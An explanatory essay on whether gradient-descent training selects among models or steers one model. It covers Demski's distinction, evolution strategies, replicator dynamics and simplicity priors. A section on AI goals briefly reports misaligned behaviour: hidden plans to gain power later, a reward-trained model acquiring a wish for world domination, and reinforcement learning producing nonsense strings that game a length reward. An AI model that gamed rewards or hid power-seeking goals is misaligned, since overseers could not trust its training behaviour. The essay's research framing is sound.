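# Is Gradient-Descent Training a Selection Among Models or the Steering of One?

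## Two ways to describe what training does

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the network, a computer runs it on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with other examples, many thousands of times or more. This procedure is called gradient descent, and almost every modern AI system, including large language models, is trained with some version of it.

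Researchers describe gradient descent in two ways. Some describe it as selection, in which training picks one network out of all those that would fit the examples. Others describe it as steering, in which feedback pushes a single network along a path. The same person will often use both descriptions in one conversation, and for many purposes the choice makes no difference. It matters when someone wants to predict how a trained network will behave in situations the training examples did not cover, and what goals, if any, it has picked up during training.

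### Weights, loss and updates

Let θ stand for the whole list of weights, which in a large language model can run to billions of entries. The loss, L(θ), is a single number for how badly the network performs when its weights are θ. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) builds it up in the usual way, with a separate loss fᵢ(θ) for each of the N training examples and the average of these as the quantity to minimize:

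L(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ fᵢ(θ)

When a language model is trained to predict text, fᵢ is large if the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

The gradient, ∇L(θ), is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little while the others stayed put. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights therefore lowers the loss, and this gives the update rule:

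θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If it is too small, training is very slow, and if it is too large, the loss oscillates or diverges (*Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics*, 2026). The computer calculates the gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer, starting from the output.

Averaging over every example before each step would take too much computation, so in practice the computer estimates the gradient for each step from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the examples. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Chance affects both which examples are in each batch and the initialization, the random weights θ₀ from which training starts.

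Developers usually train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model starts from random weights and learns to predict a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train the resulting model further, on a narrower set of examples or on human judgements of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). The update rule has the same form in both stages, but fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode most of what the model can do.

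Training happens in parameter space, the set of all possible settings of the weights. Users care about the model's input-output behaviour, which is a point in function space, the set of all such behaviours. Many points in parameter space give the same function, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the reasons. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. In networks with the common ReLU activation, which passes positive signals and blocks negative ones, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving those out of it also leaves the function unchanged. The same holds for multiplying and dividing by any other positive number, so whole curves and surfaces in parameter space give the same function. Two training runs can thus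 end far apart in parameter space and still produce models that behave identically.

### Demski's distinction

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski separated two kinds of optimization in a 2019 essay, *Selection vs Control*. He started from Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to measure optimization by how small a target a process hits in a space of possibilities. Demski thought "space of possibilities" referred to two very different things.

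His main example of selection is simulated annealing, a search method that tries candidate solutions one after another and accepts some worse ones early on. The algorithm constructs a candidate (Demski's illustration is a set of weights for a neural network), gets a score for it, and tries again. It could construct any candidate in the space. A candidate's quality does not depend on which candidates came before it, and only the final output counts. The simplest form of selection is a filter that accepts some items and rejects the rest. Natural selection is far more powerful because it repeats the filtering.

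Demski's model case for control is a heat-seeking missile. The guidance system turns sensor readings into movements during a single flight, and it never observes how another flight would have gone. Each decision affects both the outcome and which decisions remain open. This makes success harder to measure than in a search, where one can compare the output with a randomly drawn candidate. For the missile, one must first decide which other flights count as possible, what an unguided flight would look like, and what goal to score the missile against, and Demski considers all of this very subjective.

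Demski then looked for the feature that separates selection from control, and found a counterexample or a doubt for each one he tried. One candidate was the quality of feedback. A search can evaluate any option, but as evaluation takes more resources, the search has to act more like a controller, until it can't evaluate anything and must output a single untested option. But SGD has imperfect feedback, as does a chess program that estimates the worth of a move, and he still places both "solidly" on the selection side. Similarly, a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller.

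Another difference was whether earlier choices affect later ones. In a search all options stay open, whereas in a game each move changes which moves are possible later. The multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts, is harder to classify. The machines do not change with use, but Demski counts the problem as control because each pull costs or wins real money.

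Demski made more progress with the contrast between offline and online algorithms. With an offline algorithm only the end result matters, so gradient descent can run for millions of steps before the network does anything useful. An online algorithm has to perform acceptably throughout. An engineer would therefore hesitate to run SGD on a live website, because it can make a network much worse for a while before making it better. Demski called this the best definition so far, but then pointed out that evolution, plainly a selection process in his sense, looks more online than offline.

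Finally, he suggested that selection describes what goes on inside a process, where there are options, something that tries them and something that scores them, while control describes how well the process does when seen from the outside. On that reading, the two words name kinds of analysis more than kinds of object. A game-playing program is a controller when we look at its match against a person and a selection process when we look at its search through possible moves.

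Demski presented the distinction as two clusters of cases, without a formal definition, and ended the essay "somewhat confused" about the whole issue. Later writers sometimes treat the distinction as more precise than he did.

He was less hesitant about gradient descent itself, which he classed as selection. He noted that it is a local search, which tries only small modifications of the last option it tried, but he did not think this made the classification less clear. He argued that all the options are still available and the algorithm just searches a shorter list, which is like using a controller inside a search to make the search efficient.

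His answer is weaker than his confidence suggests. An engineer can start a new run anywhere in parameter space, but a run already under way computes the gradient at one point and moves from there. It does not build a set of competing networks, and the plain update rule cannot reject a step that turns out badly. In May 2026 a commenter made the same objection under *Optimisation*, a forum post that lists gradient descent among selective processes. Someone replied that each update is a selection among possible local steps. That claim needs separate examination.

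### The two descriptions applied to training

Everyone would call some of what happens in a machine-learning project selection. Engineers save copies of the network during a run, repeat the run with several learning rates, score the copies on held-out data and keep the best. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) separates this selection from training. A training procedure A takes the data, the optimizer and its settings, any constraints on training, the initialization and the order of the mini-batches, and produces a trajectory of weights θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_T. A selection step S then uses validation data to choose one point from the trajectories. The disagreement is over whether A is also selection or is better described as steering.

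On the selection description, the training data determine a set of weight settings that fit, and A delivers one of them. Which one depends on an inductive bias, a fixed preference or probability over the set that one can state without following the run. People tend to use this description when they ask why networks generalize, that is, do well on examples outside the training data. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* presents the puzzle this way. Large networks can represent almost any function, and only some of the functions that fit a data set generalize, yet training very often selects one that does. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes learning algorithms as searching through a space of possible parameters.

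The most literal version of selection replaces gradient descent with guess and check, in which a computer draws random weights until a draw fits the training data. According to the volume hypothesis, networks trained this way would still generalize. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) examines this hypothesis.

On the steering description, the final weights are the initial weights plus the sum of all the updates, and the computer calculated each update from the behaviour of the network as it stood at that moment. A network that would fit the data superbly is irrelevant if no sequence of small improvements leads to it. ("Steering" in this sense always means changing the weights; interpretability researchers also use the word for adding vectors to a running model's activations, which leaves the weights alone.)

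*Models don't get reward* urges readers to see reinforcement learning as selection. One reader objected in the comments that a model with very high reward may have neighbours in parameter space that all score badly, in which case there is no path to it. The post's writer agreed. He said that by "selection pressure towards a model" he had meant that such a model would score highly, and that whether SGD was likely to reach it was an open question. Many arguments start from the claim that a model would score highly and then assume that SGD is likely to reach it.

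A network with two weights shows how the two descriptions differ and how they can agree. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. A simplified version is a model that gives each object the score a·d + b·r, where d is 1 for doors and r is 1 for red things. In training, every door is red and nothing else is. Training should bring the score of a red door to 1, so the loss is (a + b − 1)². Every pair of weights with a + b = 1 fits perfectly. These pairs form a line, and they give different functions. For example, (1, 0) responds only to whether an object is a door, and (0, 1) only to whether it is red.

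Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, because the gradient for each is 2(a + b − 1), so the difference a − b stays constant. From (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to (0.2, 0.2), then (0.32, 0.32), and converge on (0.5, 0.5). From (0.8, 0) they converge on (0.9, 0.1), a model that gives a blue door 0.9 and a red apple 0.1. From (0, 0.8) they converge on (0.1, 0.9), which reverses those scores. All three models have zero loss, so a list of the solutions that fit isn't enough to predict which one a run will reach, but the starting point determines it exactly.

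Each run's path determines where it ends, but the selection description exactly predicts the distribution of final models over many runs. Suppose we draw both starting weights at random from the same bell curve centred on zero and repeat the run many times. The final models will be spread along the line. Guess and check with the same bell curve gives the same spread, because the difference a − b is statistically independent of the sum a + b, so requiring the sum to be 1 doesn't change the distribution of the difference. A real network is not linear in its weights, so the two descriptions may not agree there, and we would have to measure whether they do.

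### Observations that separate them

The obvious test is whether the outcome of training depends on the starting point. Zhao and colleagues write that outcomes can be highly sensitive to initialization and to the details of the optimizer, which seems to favour steering. But two runs may differ only by a reshuffling of neurons, so the comparison has to be between the functions they learn. Even if those functions differ, the two-weight model shows that this is compatible with selection, as long as the runs vary as random draws from the fitting set would. Stronger evidence for steering would be that outcomes occur at different frequencies than they would in such draws, or that a feature of the initialization carries through to behaviour in a way the fitting set does not predict.

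Changing the order of the data is a cleaner test. Shuffling the examples does not change which networks fit all of them, so if training on the same data in a different order reliably produces a model that behaves differently, knowing which networks fit the data was not enough to predict the result. Training in stages gives less clear evidence. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* points to catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning on one skill ruins performance on another. This shows that order matters, but the final model no longer fits the earlier data, so a defender of selection can answer that training has moved to a different set of solutions.

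How far training moves the weights also matters. If they move only a short way, the relevant solutions are those near the starting point, and a survey of all the networks that fit the training data will mostly count ones the run could never have reached. Moving them further leaves more room for the starting point's influence to fade, but doesn't guarantee it. Distance matters most in fine-tuning, which starts from a capable model rather than random weights.

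All three raise the question of whether we can predict what training produces from the set of solutions that fit and the probability of drawing each at initialization. The direct test is to find solutions that fit by another method, ideally guess and check, and compare the resulting functions with those from gradient descent. The path that training takes has to be part of the explanation only where the functions differ in kind or frequency.

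### Why this matters for an AI system's goals

Training compares outputs with what the examples call for, and models that behave alike on those examples can behave differently afterwards. The comments under *Models don't get reward* discuss a real counterpart to the imaginary red-door agent, an agent in the video game CoinRun that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level and kept heading right when the coin was on the left. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* extends the worry to more capable systems, in which the same good conduct in training might come from a desire for reward, a plan to gain power later, or a jumble of habits that happened to score well, with radically different results once the system is in use. The context of training can also matter. In an example from Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a model trained to cheat also developed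 a desire for world domination, but that desire did not appear when the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training. Someone who thinks of training as selection will try to predict such a system's goals by asking which kinds of model are most common, or most favoured, among those that fit the examples, as counting arguments do, while someone who thinks of it as steering has to ask what the network was like when the relevant training began and how the updates changed it.

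## A gradient step as a choice among nearby models

The claim that each update is a selection among possible local steps has a precise version. Let g be the gradient at the current weights θ, and let δ be a small change to those weights. Over short distances the loss is nearly linear, so

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ

where g·δ multiplies each entry of the gradient by the change in the matching weight and adds up the results. Now take every change whose length ‖δ‖ is at most some small number ε. These changes fill a ball around θ, and we can ask which of them gives the lowest predicted loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·δ can't go below −‖g‖‖δ‖, and it reaches that value only when δ points exactly opposite to g. The best change is therefore

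δ = −εg/‖g‖

with a predicted drop in loss of ε‖g‖. Gradient descent makes this move with ε = η‖g‖. The learning rate also comes out directly if we replace the ball with a charge for distance, because the change that minimizes g·δ + ‖δ‖²/(2η) is −ηg.

In the two-weight model, the first step from (0, 0) goes to (0.2, 0.2), a distance of about 0.28, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.36. A step of the same length that changes only the first weight would lower the loss to 0.51. The linear formula predicts a loss of 0.2 after the gradient step, which is too low because the loss function is curved.

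Which step is best depends on how we measure distance. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025) works out the general case in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. If a matrix M determines how distance is measured in each direction, the best step of a fixed length is proportional to M times the direction of steepest improvement. Newton's method takes M from the curvature of the loss, while gradient descent treats all directions alike. The choice of distance matters because different weight settings can give the same function. Suppose a network multiplies its input by u and then by v. The settings (1, 1) and (2, ½) behave identically, but a small gradient step changes the product uv about twice as much from the second as from the first. So a gradient step is the best one among nearby weight settings, by the ordinary measure of distance,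 but may not be the best among nearby functions.

The computer chooses the step without building any of the infinitely many networks in the ball. It runs the current network forwards and backwards to get the slope for every weight at once, and the formula then gives the step. In *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, David Manheim proposed adding "direct solution" to Demski's distinction as an extreme case, for problems where one can calculate the optimum without looking through the options. A gradient step fits that description well, except that it solves a linear approximation of the real problem.

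### Searching the ball by trial

Suppose we did carry out the search literally, by testing 1,000 random steps of equal length and keeping the best. In a space with d dimensions, the share of a random step's length that lies along the gradient is typically about 1/√d, or about 1/32,000 for a billion weights. The best of the 1,000 steps would typically have a little over three times that share, so to first order it would reduce the loss by about one ten-thousandth as much as a gradient step of the same length. To reach even one per cent of the gradient step's reduction, we would expect to need a number of random steps with more than 21,000 digits.

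The same 1,000 tests are worth more if we combine them. Evolution strategies, or ES, is a family of training methods that does this. Write R for a reward, where higher is better, ε for a list of random numbers from the standard bell curve, one per weight, and σ for the size of the perturbation. Then

∇E[R(θ + σε)] = (1/σ) · E[R(θ + σε) ε]

where E is the average over random draws. The left side is the gradient of the average reward in a cloud of networks around θ. The right side contains only rewards and random numbers, so a computer can estimate it without backpropagation. To see why it works, suppose that R is linear near θ, with gradient g, so that R(θ + σε) = R(θ) + σ g·ε. Multiply this by ε and average. The first term vanishes, because ε averages to zero, and the second leaves σg, because the entries of ε are independent and have variance one. Dividing by σ gives g. The general proof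 differentiates the bell curve instead of R, so the formula also holds for rewards that jump.

ES tests a population, as a selection process does, but the network it produces is generally not one of those tested. The usual version rescales the rewards to average zero, so networks that scored below average get negative weights and the update moves away from them. With 1,000 perturbations, a billion parameters and exact rewards, the update improves the reward by about a thousandth as much as an equally long gradient step would, which is about ten times the improvement from keeping the best candidate.

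How closely ES follows the true gradient depends on the size of the perturbations, σ. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a broad class of objectives, the update converges to the true gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of weights, d, grows. Their experiments used populations of up to about a million.

Selection can approximate gradient descent without a population of models. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a recognizable form of selection that uses a single network. The computer adds a small random number to every weight and measures the loss again. If the loss has not risen, it keeps the mutated network. If the loss has risen by ΔL, it keeps the mutated network with probability e^(−βΔL), where β sets how strict the test is, and otherwise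 restores the old weights. In the limit of very small mutations with variance σ², the weights follow gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2, plus random noise. If the computer rejects every mutation that raises the loss, the network still moves down the gradient on average, but at a speed that does not depend on how steep the gradient is.

The researchers checked this on a network with 90 weights and on a deeper one with 7,489. The average of 1,000 runs on the smaller network, and of 100 on the deeper one, stayed close to the path of gradient descent. Individual runs scattered around that path, and in a test that sometimes accepted worse networks, they looked little like it. By the researchers' formulas, the average gain from one mutation under the strict rule is 1/√(2πd) of the gain from an equally long gradient step, where d is the number of weights. That is about 1/220 for the deeper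 network and about 1/79,000 for one with a billion weights.

### Whether the resulting models differ

These results concern very small steps or averages over many samples. Language models trained by ES are far from both conditions, and for them the procedure does affect the result. ES is usually compared with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that sample answers from the model, score them, and use backpropagation to make the high-scoring answers more probable. ES makes random changes to the weights instead of sampling different answers at random.

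In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied ES to all the weights of seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, testing only 30 perturbed copies per update. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. They gave every method the same number of training evaluations and tuned the reinforcement learning settings for each model, but kept the ES settings fixed. On average, ES raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. On the smallest model, ES reached 14.4% accuracy and reinforcement learning at most 0.5%.

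In a second experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-weight model for short answers. When GRPO had a weak penalty, or none, for departing from the original model, it sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols that earned a high reward. ES never did this, even though it had no such penalty. They suggest that ES is less prone to this because it rewards a whole neighbourhood of networks, and an isolated network that exploits the reward usually has neighbours that score poorly. They don't yet have direct evidence for this hypothesis.

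In August 2026 members of the same group followed this up with *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), which measures how many different problems a model can solve if it may try repeatedly. The measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. On grade-school mathematics, with models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights, ES and reinforcement learning typically drew level at k = 2, and ES led from there on. For some models the untrained original eventually overtook the reinforcement learning version too, so that training had made some problems harder to solve at all. For a 7-billion-weight model, Hayes and colleagues also counted the problems gained and lost against the original:

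| Benchmark | Gained, ES | Gained, RL | Lost, ES | Lost, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Olympiad Bench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

The pattern held for models with up to 32 billion weights. But for the models trained on harder mathematics, the reinforcement learning versions were public models trained by other groups, so differences in training recipe may explain part of the gap. The laboratory behind both papers also develops ES, which makes independent tests more valuable.

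One such test was less favourable to ES. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-weight model on four tasks in turn, with 100 ES updates per task. ES and GRPO reached similar accuracy on most of the tasks. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test that was not part of the training, the ES model fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model rose slightly to 78.3%. On an instruction-following test, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. ES may therefore preserve a model's abilities in the area it was trained on, as Hayes and colleagues found for mathematics, but still disturb its abilities elsewhere.

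Hoy and colleagues also measured how the weights had changed. ES had moved them 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO, in a nearly perpendicular direction. Yet accuracy never dropped sharply along the straight line between the two trained models. Their explanation is that most of an ES update is a random walk through directions that hardly affect the task. For such a walk, the squared distance should be α²dT/N, where α is the learning rate, d the number of weights, T the number of updates and N the population. With their settings and four billion weights, the formula predicts a distance of 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, and they measured 87.28 and 173.00.

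This also explains how 30 samples can train billions of weights. Each update points almost entirely in useless directions, but long steps in those directions do little harm, so the small useful part adds up. The weights also move a long way at random, so different ways of finding a good local step can produce different models with similar scores.

Still, these studies don't compare selection with steering, because ES and GRPO both start from one pretrained model and change it repeatedly in response to feedback. They also don't compare ES with gradient descent on fixed examples. The nearest evidence is 2017 work, cited by Qiu and colleagues, in which ES with a large enough population approximated stochastic gradient descent on a network of the type used for images, with about three million weights.

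### Natural selection as gradient ascent

The likeness between training and evolution has exact mathematical forms, and each rests on particular assumptions. Frank starts from the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

Here θ is the trait, θ̄ its average in the population, and w relative fitness, the factor by which each type's share changes. The first term, the covariance between fitness and the trait, measures the effect of some types becoming more common. The second measures the effect of changes in the types themselves. If half of a population has θ = 0 and fitness 0.5, and the other half has θ = 1 and fitness 1.5, the average moves from 0.5 to 0.75, entirely because of the first term.

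With many traits, the first term becomes Mf, where f holds the slopes of fitness with respect to each trait and M is the covariance matrix of the traits. Frank then lets the population shrink towards a single point. The slopes become a gradient. The covariances go to zero, so another matrix has to replace them. If we choose the learning rate times the identity matrix, the result is gradient descent. The engineer chooses M in training, whereas in an evolving population M describes the variation that exists, so selection cannot move the traits in a direction in which no individuals differ.

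Frank says explicitly that his law is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis, so we can't use it to determine whether a process contains competing candidates. If we apply the Price equation literally to one network, there is no variation, so the covariance is zero and the whole gradient step falls into the second term, which does not represent selection.

The replicator equation models a population of types whose shares pᵢ grow or shrink according to fitness. As *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) gives it,

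dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − F)

where fᵢ is the fitness of type i and F is the average fitness. With fixed fitnesses, this is steepest ascent of average fitness, provided we measure distance with the Fisher metric, in which a change in a type's share counts for more when the share is small. The reasoning is the same as for the ball: among all changes in the shares with a given Fisher length, the one in the replicator equation raises average fitness the most. Mathematicians call this a natural-gradient flow. The result has limits, since fitness may depend on which other types are present, and *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) notes that the general replicator equation is not always a gradient flow.

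*Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games* (Jaćimović, 2022) connects this with ES by showing that, when the population is restricted to a bell-shaped distribution, the replicator equation becomes a natural-gradient flow of the distribution's parameters. Natural evolution strategies are based on the same principle, and the method of Qiu and colleagues is a simplified version of them.

The replicator equation describes how a distribution over types changes. A type whose share is zero stays at zero. Frank shows that Bayesian updating has the same form, with the likelihood of each hypothesis in the role of fitness. This is close to the selection description of a whole training run, in which the data filter a prior over networks. Gradient descent on the weights moves a single point to places where no network was before. Replicator dynamics and gradient descent are both gradient flows, but in different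 spaces, and the similarity of their equations doesn't make one a model of the other.

### How selective a single step is

Manheim considered gradient descent "a bit closer to control" because the process navigates through the space, but he still called it selection in almost all applications. Later in the same essay he placed it somewhere between the two. In his rocket design example, an engineer could estimate a gradient by building and launching many rockets that differ slightly in a few dimensions, so the candidates would actually exist. Usually the engineer would simulate these variants instead, and with backpropagation even simulating them is unnecessary.

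The sceptic in the forum discussion of *Optimisation* objected that in the other examples of selection a population varies, something culls it, and the process repeats, whereas gradient descent has "no pool of candidates, no acceptance / rejection, no competition". The defender answered that gradient descent and natural selection both work locally, with little foresight, in a very high-dimensional space, and that one can regard the possible steps as competing on their estimated loss. He granted that such processes differ in practice in how they generate proposals and which ones they promote. The likeness between the two is one reason writers turn to evolution when they discuss the goals AI systems might acquire.

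The sceptic is right that gradient descent doesn't accept or reject candidate models, and the defender is right that the gradient step would win a competition among nearby models if there were one. Whitelam and colleagues' procedure does accept and reject proposals, and on average it moves in the same direction as the gradient step. The two descriptions therefore agree on the expected motion when steps are very small. They differ greatly in how much computation they need, because testing proposals becomes less efficient as the number of weights grows. With larger steps, sampling noise can also produce a different model.

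By Demski's criteria, a gradient step is partly selection and partly control. Any change in the ball could have been the answer, as in a selection process. But the computer evaluates only the current network, and the step outputs an untested option, which is where Demski thought a search without evaluations turns into a controller. Plain gradient descent also keeps the new weights even if they are worse. In the two-weight model, a learning rate of 0.6 sends (0, 0) to (1.2, 1.2), which raises the loss from 1 to 1.96, and the run continues from there. Each step also determines which networks the next step can reach, as in control, although an engineer who has saved a copy can go back. Demski's contrast between offline and online algorithms applies to a whole run, so it can't settle the status of one step. Demski's last suggestion is that selection describes the inside of a process and control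 describes its outward performance. A gradient step fits the reverse, because it looks like the choice of the best neighbour from outside, while no options are tried inside.

Calling the step a selection is therefore defensible, but it tells us little about the whole run. Moving to the best neighbour at each step need not lead to the best network overall, or to the one most often drawn from all the networks that fit the data. The two-weight runs from (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) took the best available direction at every step and still ended at different networks.

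## Counting functions and measuring the weights that produce them

To forecast where training runs will end, we need to know how common each possible outcome is. We could list the functions that fit the training data and treat them as equally likely, or we could measure how much of parameter space produces each function and treat functions produced by more of it as more likely. The two methods give very different forecasts because some functions correspond to vastly more weight settings than others.

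Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) developed the second method in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*. Their parameter-function map takes each weight setting θ to the function f_θ that the network computes with those weights. The prior P(f) is the probability of getting the function f when we draw θ from the initialization distribution. To keep the functions countable, researchers usually identify a function by its outputs on a fixed, finite list of inputs.

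Given a training set S, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

P(f|S) = P(S|f) · P(f) / P(S)

If the training answers contain no noise, P(S|f) is 1 when f gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. P(S) is the probability that a randomly drawn network fits all the examples, which is the sum of P(f) over the functions that fit. So the posterior is the prior restricted to those functions and rescaled to add up to 1. The guess-and-check procedure samples from exactly this distribution. If two functions both fit, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as at initialization.

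### A network with 2^128 possible functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues chose a problem small enough to study by random sampling. Their network takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible input combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network has two hidden layers of 40 neurons and can express almost all of them. The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up.

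The probability of the function ranked r by frequency closely followed 1/(r · ln 2^128), or roughly 1/(89r). By this formula, the most common function comes up in just over 1% of draws, and the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws cover only about the top ten of those orders, so the rest is extrapolation. The spread of the random weights had little effect on the curve.

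The common functions were also simple. To measure the complexity K(f) of a function, the researchers wrote its 128 outputs as a string and applied a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is low for strings that compress well. A bound from algorithmic information theory,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where a and b are constants that don't depend on f, predicts that only simple functions can have high probability, and the samples agreed with it.

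Suppose we train the network on 64 of the 128 inputs. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit those examples perfectly, one for each way of labelling the other 64 inputs. Exactly half of these functions output 1 on any given unseen input, so if we count them equally, each unseen input has a 50% chance of output 1, whatever the training examples were. If we weight them by volume instead, and the most common function in the ranking fits the examples, its posterior probability is at least its prior probability, which is more than 1%. Under equal counting, its posterior probability would be about one in 2 × 10^19. Anyone who argues by counting the goals an AI system might acquire has to choose between the same two methods.

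Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested how much the prior matters by changing it. They used a ten-layer tanh network because widening the spread of its starting weights, σ_w, weakens its preference for simple functions. They trained it on 64 of 128 inputs until it fit them all, tested it on the rest, and repeated this from 1,000 random starts. When the target function was simple, the network with σ_w = 8 made many more errors than the one with σ_w = 1. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

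σ_w = 8 fails even though its prior still strongly favours simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions there are about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. But the number of functions grows roughly as 2^K with complexity K. With σ_w = 1, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^(−K), which cancels this growth, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), the total at each level would grow as 2^(0.1K). Functions 100 units more complex would then be about 1,000 times as probable together, though each would be far less probable than a simple one. To forecast the kind of function that training will find, we therefore have to add up the volume of all functions of each kind.

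The training data then rule out any function that gets a training example wrong. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs gets m randomly chosen examples right with probability (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.1 and m = 64, that is about one in 850. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this probability by the prior to predict how complex the learned function would be, and the prediction captured the main trends in networks trained with a variant of SGD.

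Still, σ_w sets both the prior and where training starts, so someone who prefers the steering description would also expect it to affect the result. Mingard and colleagues did the exact calculations only for this small problem. For standard image data sets, they showed that error rose with σ_w, but the systems were too large for them to calculate the likelihoods. They offer the prior as an explanation of why large networks generalize at all. They expect the optimizer to add its own biases, and think that much of the recent progress of systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from those biases.

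### A linear model in which training samples the posterior

In the red-door model, many training runs gave the same spread of final weights as guess and check. We can use a second linear model to work out what this means for a prediction on an unseen input. Let the model be f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained on a single example with input x = (1, 2) and answer y = 5. The loss is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², so every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly. On the unseen input (1, 0), the model predicts w₁, which can be any number on that line.

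The gradient is 2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) · (1, 2), so each step moves the weights along (1, 2). With a learning rate of 0.05, each step halves the remaining error. From (0, 0) the weights go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), and converge on (1, 2). From (3, 0) they go to (3.2, 0.4), then (3.3, 0.6), and converge on (3.4, 0.8). The first run predicts 1 for the unseen input and the second predicts 3.4.

Next, draw the starting weights from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each weight. We can split any starting point into a part along (1, 2) and a part along the perpendicular direction (2, −1). Training replaces the first part with the value that fits the example and leaves the second part alone. Every run therefore ends at

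(1, 2) + z · (2, −1)/√5

where z is the perpendicular part of the starting point. Since z follows a standard Gaussian, the prediction for (1, 0) is 1 + 2z/√5, which has mean 1 and standard deviation 2/√5 ≈ 0.89.

We can instead condition the same Gaussian on the example without training, by keeping only the draws with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. This fixes the part along (1, 2) but, as in the red-door model, doesn't change the distribution of the perpendicular part. So z still follows a standard Gaussian, and conditioning and gradient descent give exactly the same distribution. In practice, guess and check would need some tolerance. If it accepted answers between 4.95 and 5.05, it would keep about one draw in 700, whereas gradient descent turns every starting point into a solution.

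Each run here steers a single model, and the runs together are a sample from the posterior. The second run was unusual, since only about one run in 270 would predict 3.4 or more for the unseen input.

The result is a case of a theorem by Matthews and colleagues. In linear regression with more weights than examples and no noise in the answers, drawing the weights from the prior and running gradient descent to convergence is equivalent to sampling from the posterior. Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020) use the theorem in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* to connect training speed with Bayesian model comparison.

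But gradient descent matches conditioning only when the update rule fits the starting distribution. Suppose w₁ starts with standard deviation 2 and w₂ with 1. Gradient descent still moves the weights along (1, 2), and the prediction for (1, 0) has mean 1 and standard deviation 1.65. Conditioning the new Gaussian on the example gives mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1.41, because more of the correction goes to the weight that varies more. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) gives the general formula, in which a posterior sample is a prior draw plus a correction that contains the prior's covariance matrix. We can restore the match by multiplying each weight's update by that weight's starting variance, which amounts to choosing a different matrix M in Frank's general law.

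Neural networks are not linear in their weights, and Lyle and colleagues note that SGD on non-linear models lacks this exact interpretation. Extremely wide networks can behave almost linearly during training, but *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains that a collection of infinitely wide networks trained with squared error still does not sample a posterior. Adding a fixed random function to each network restores the property. According to *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (2022), the equality holds if we train only the last layer and fails if we train them all. It fails because, much as in the case of unequal starting spreads, the random starting functions vary in one pattern and training all the layers corrects them according to another.

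### The volume around a trained network

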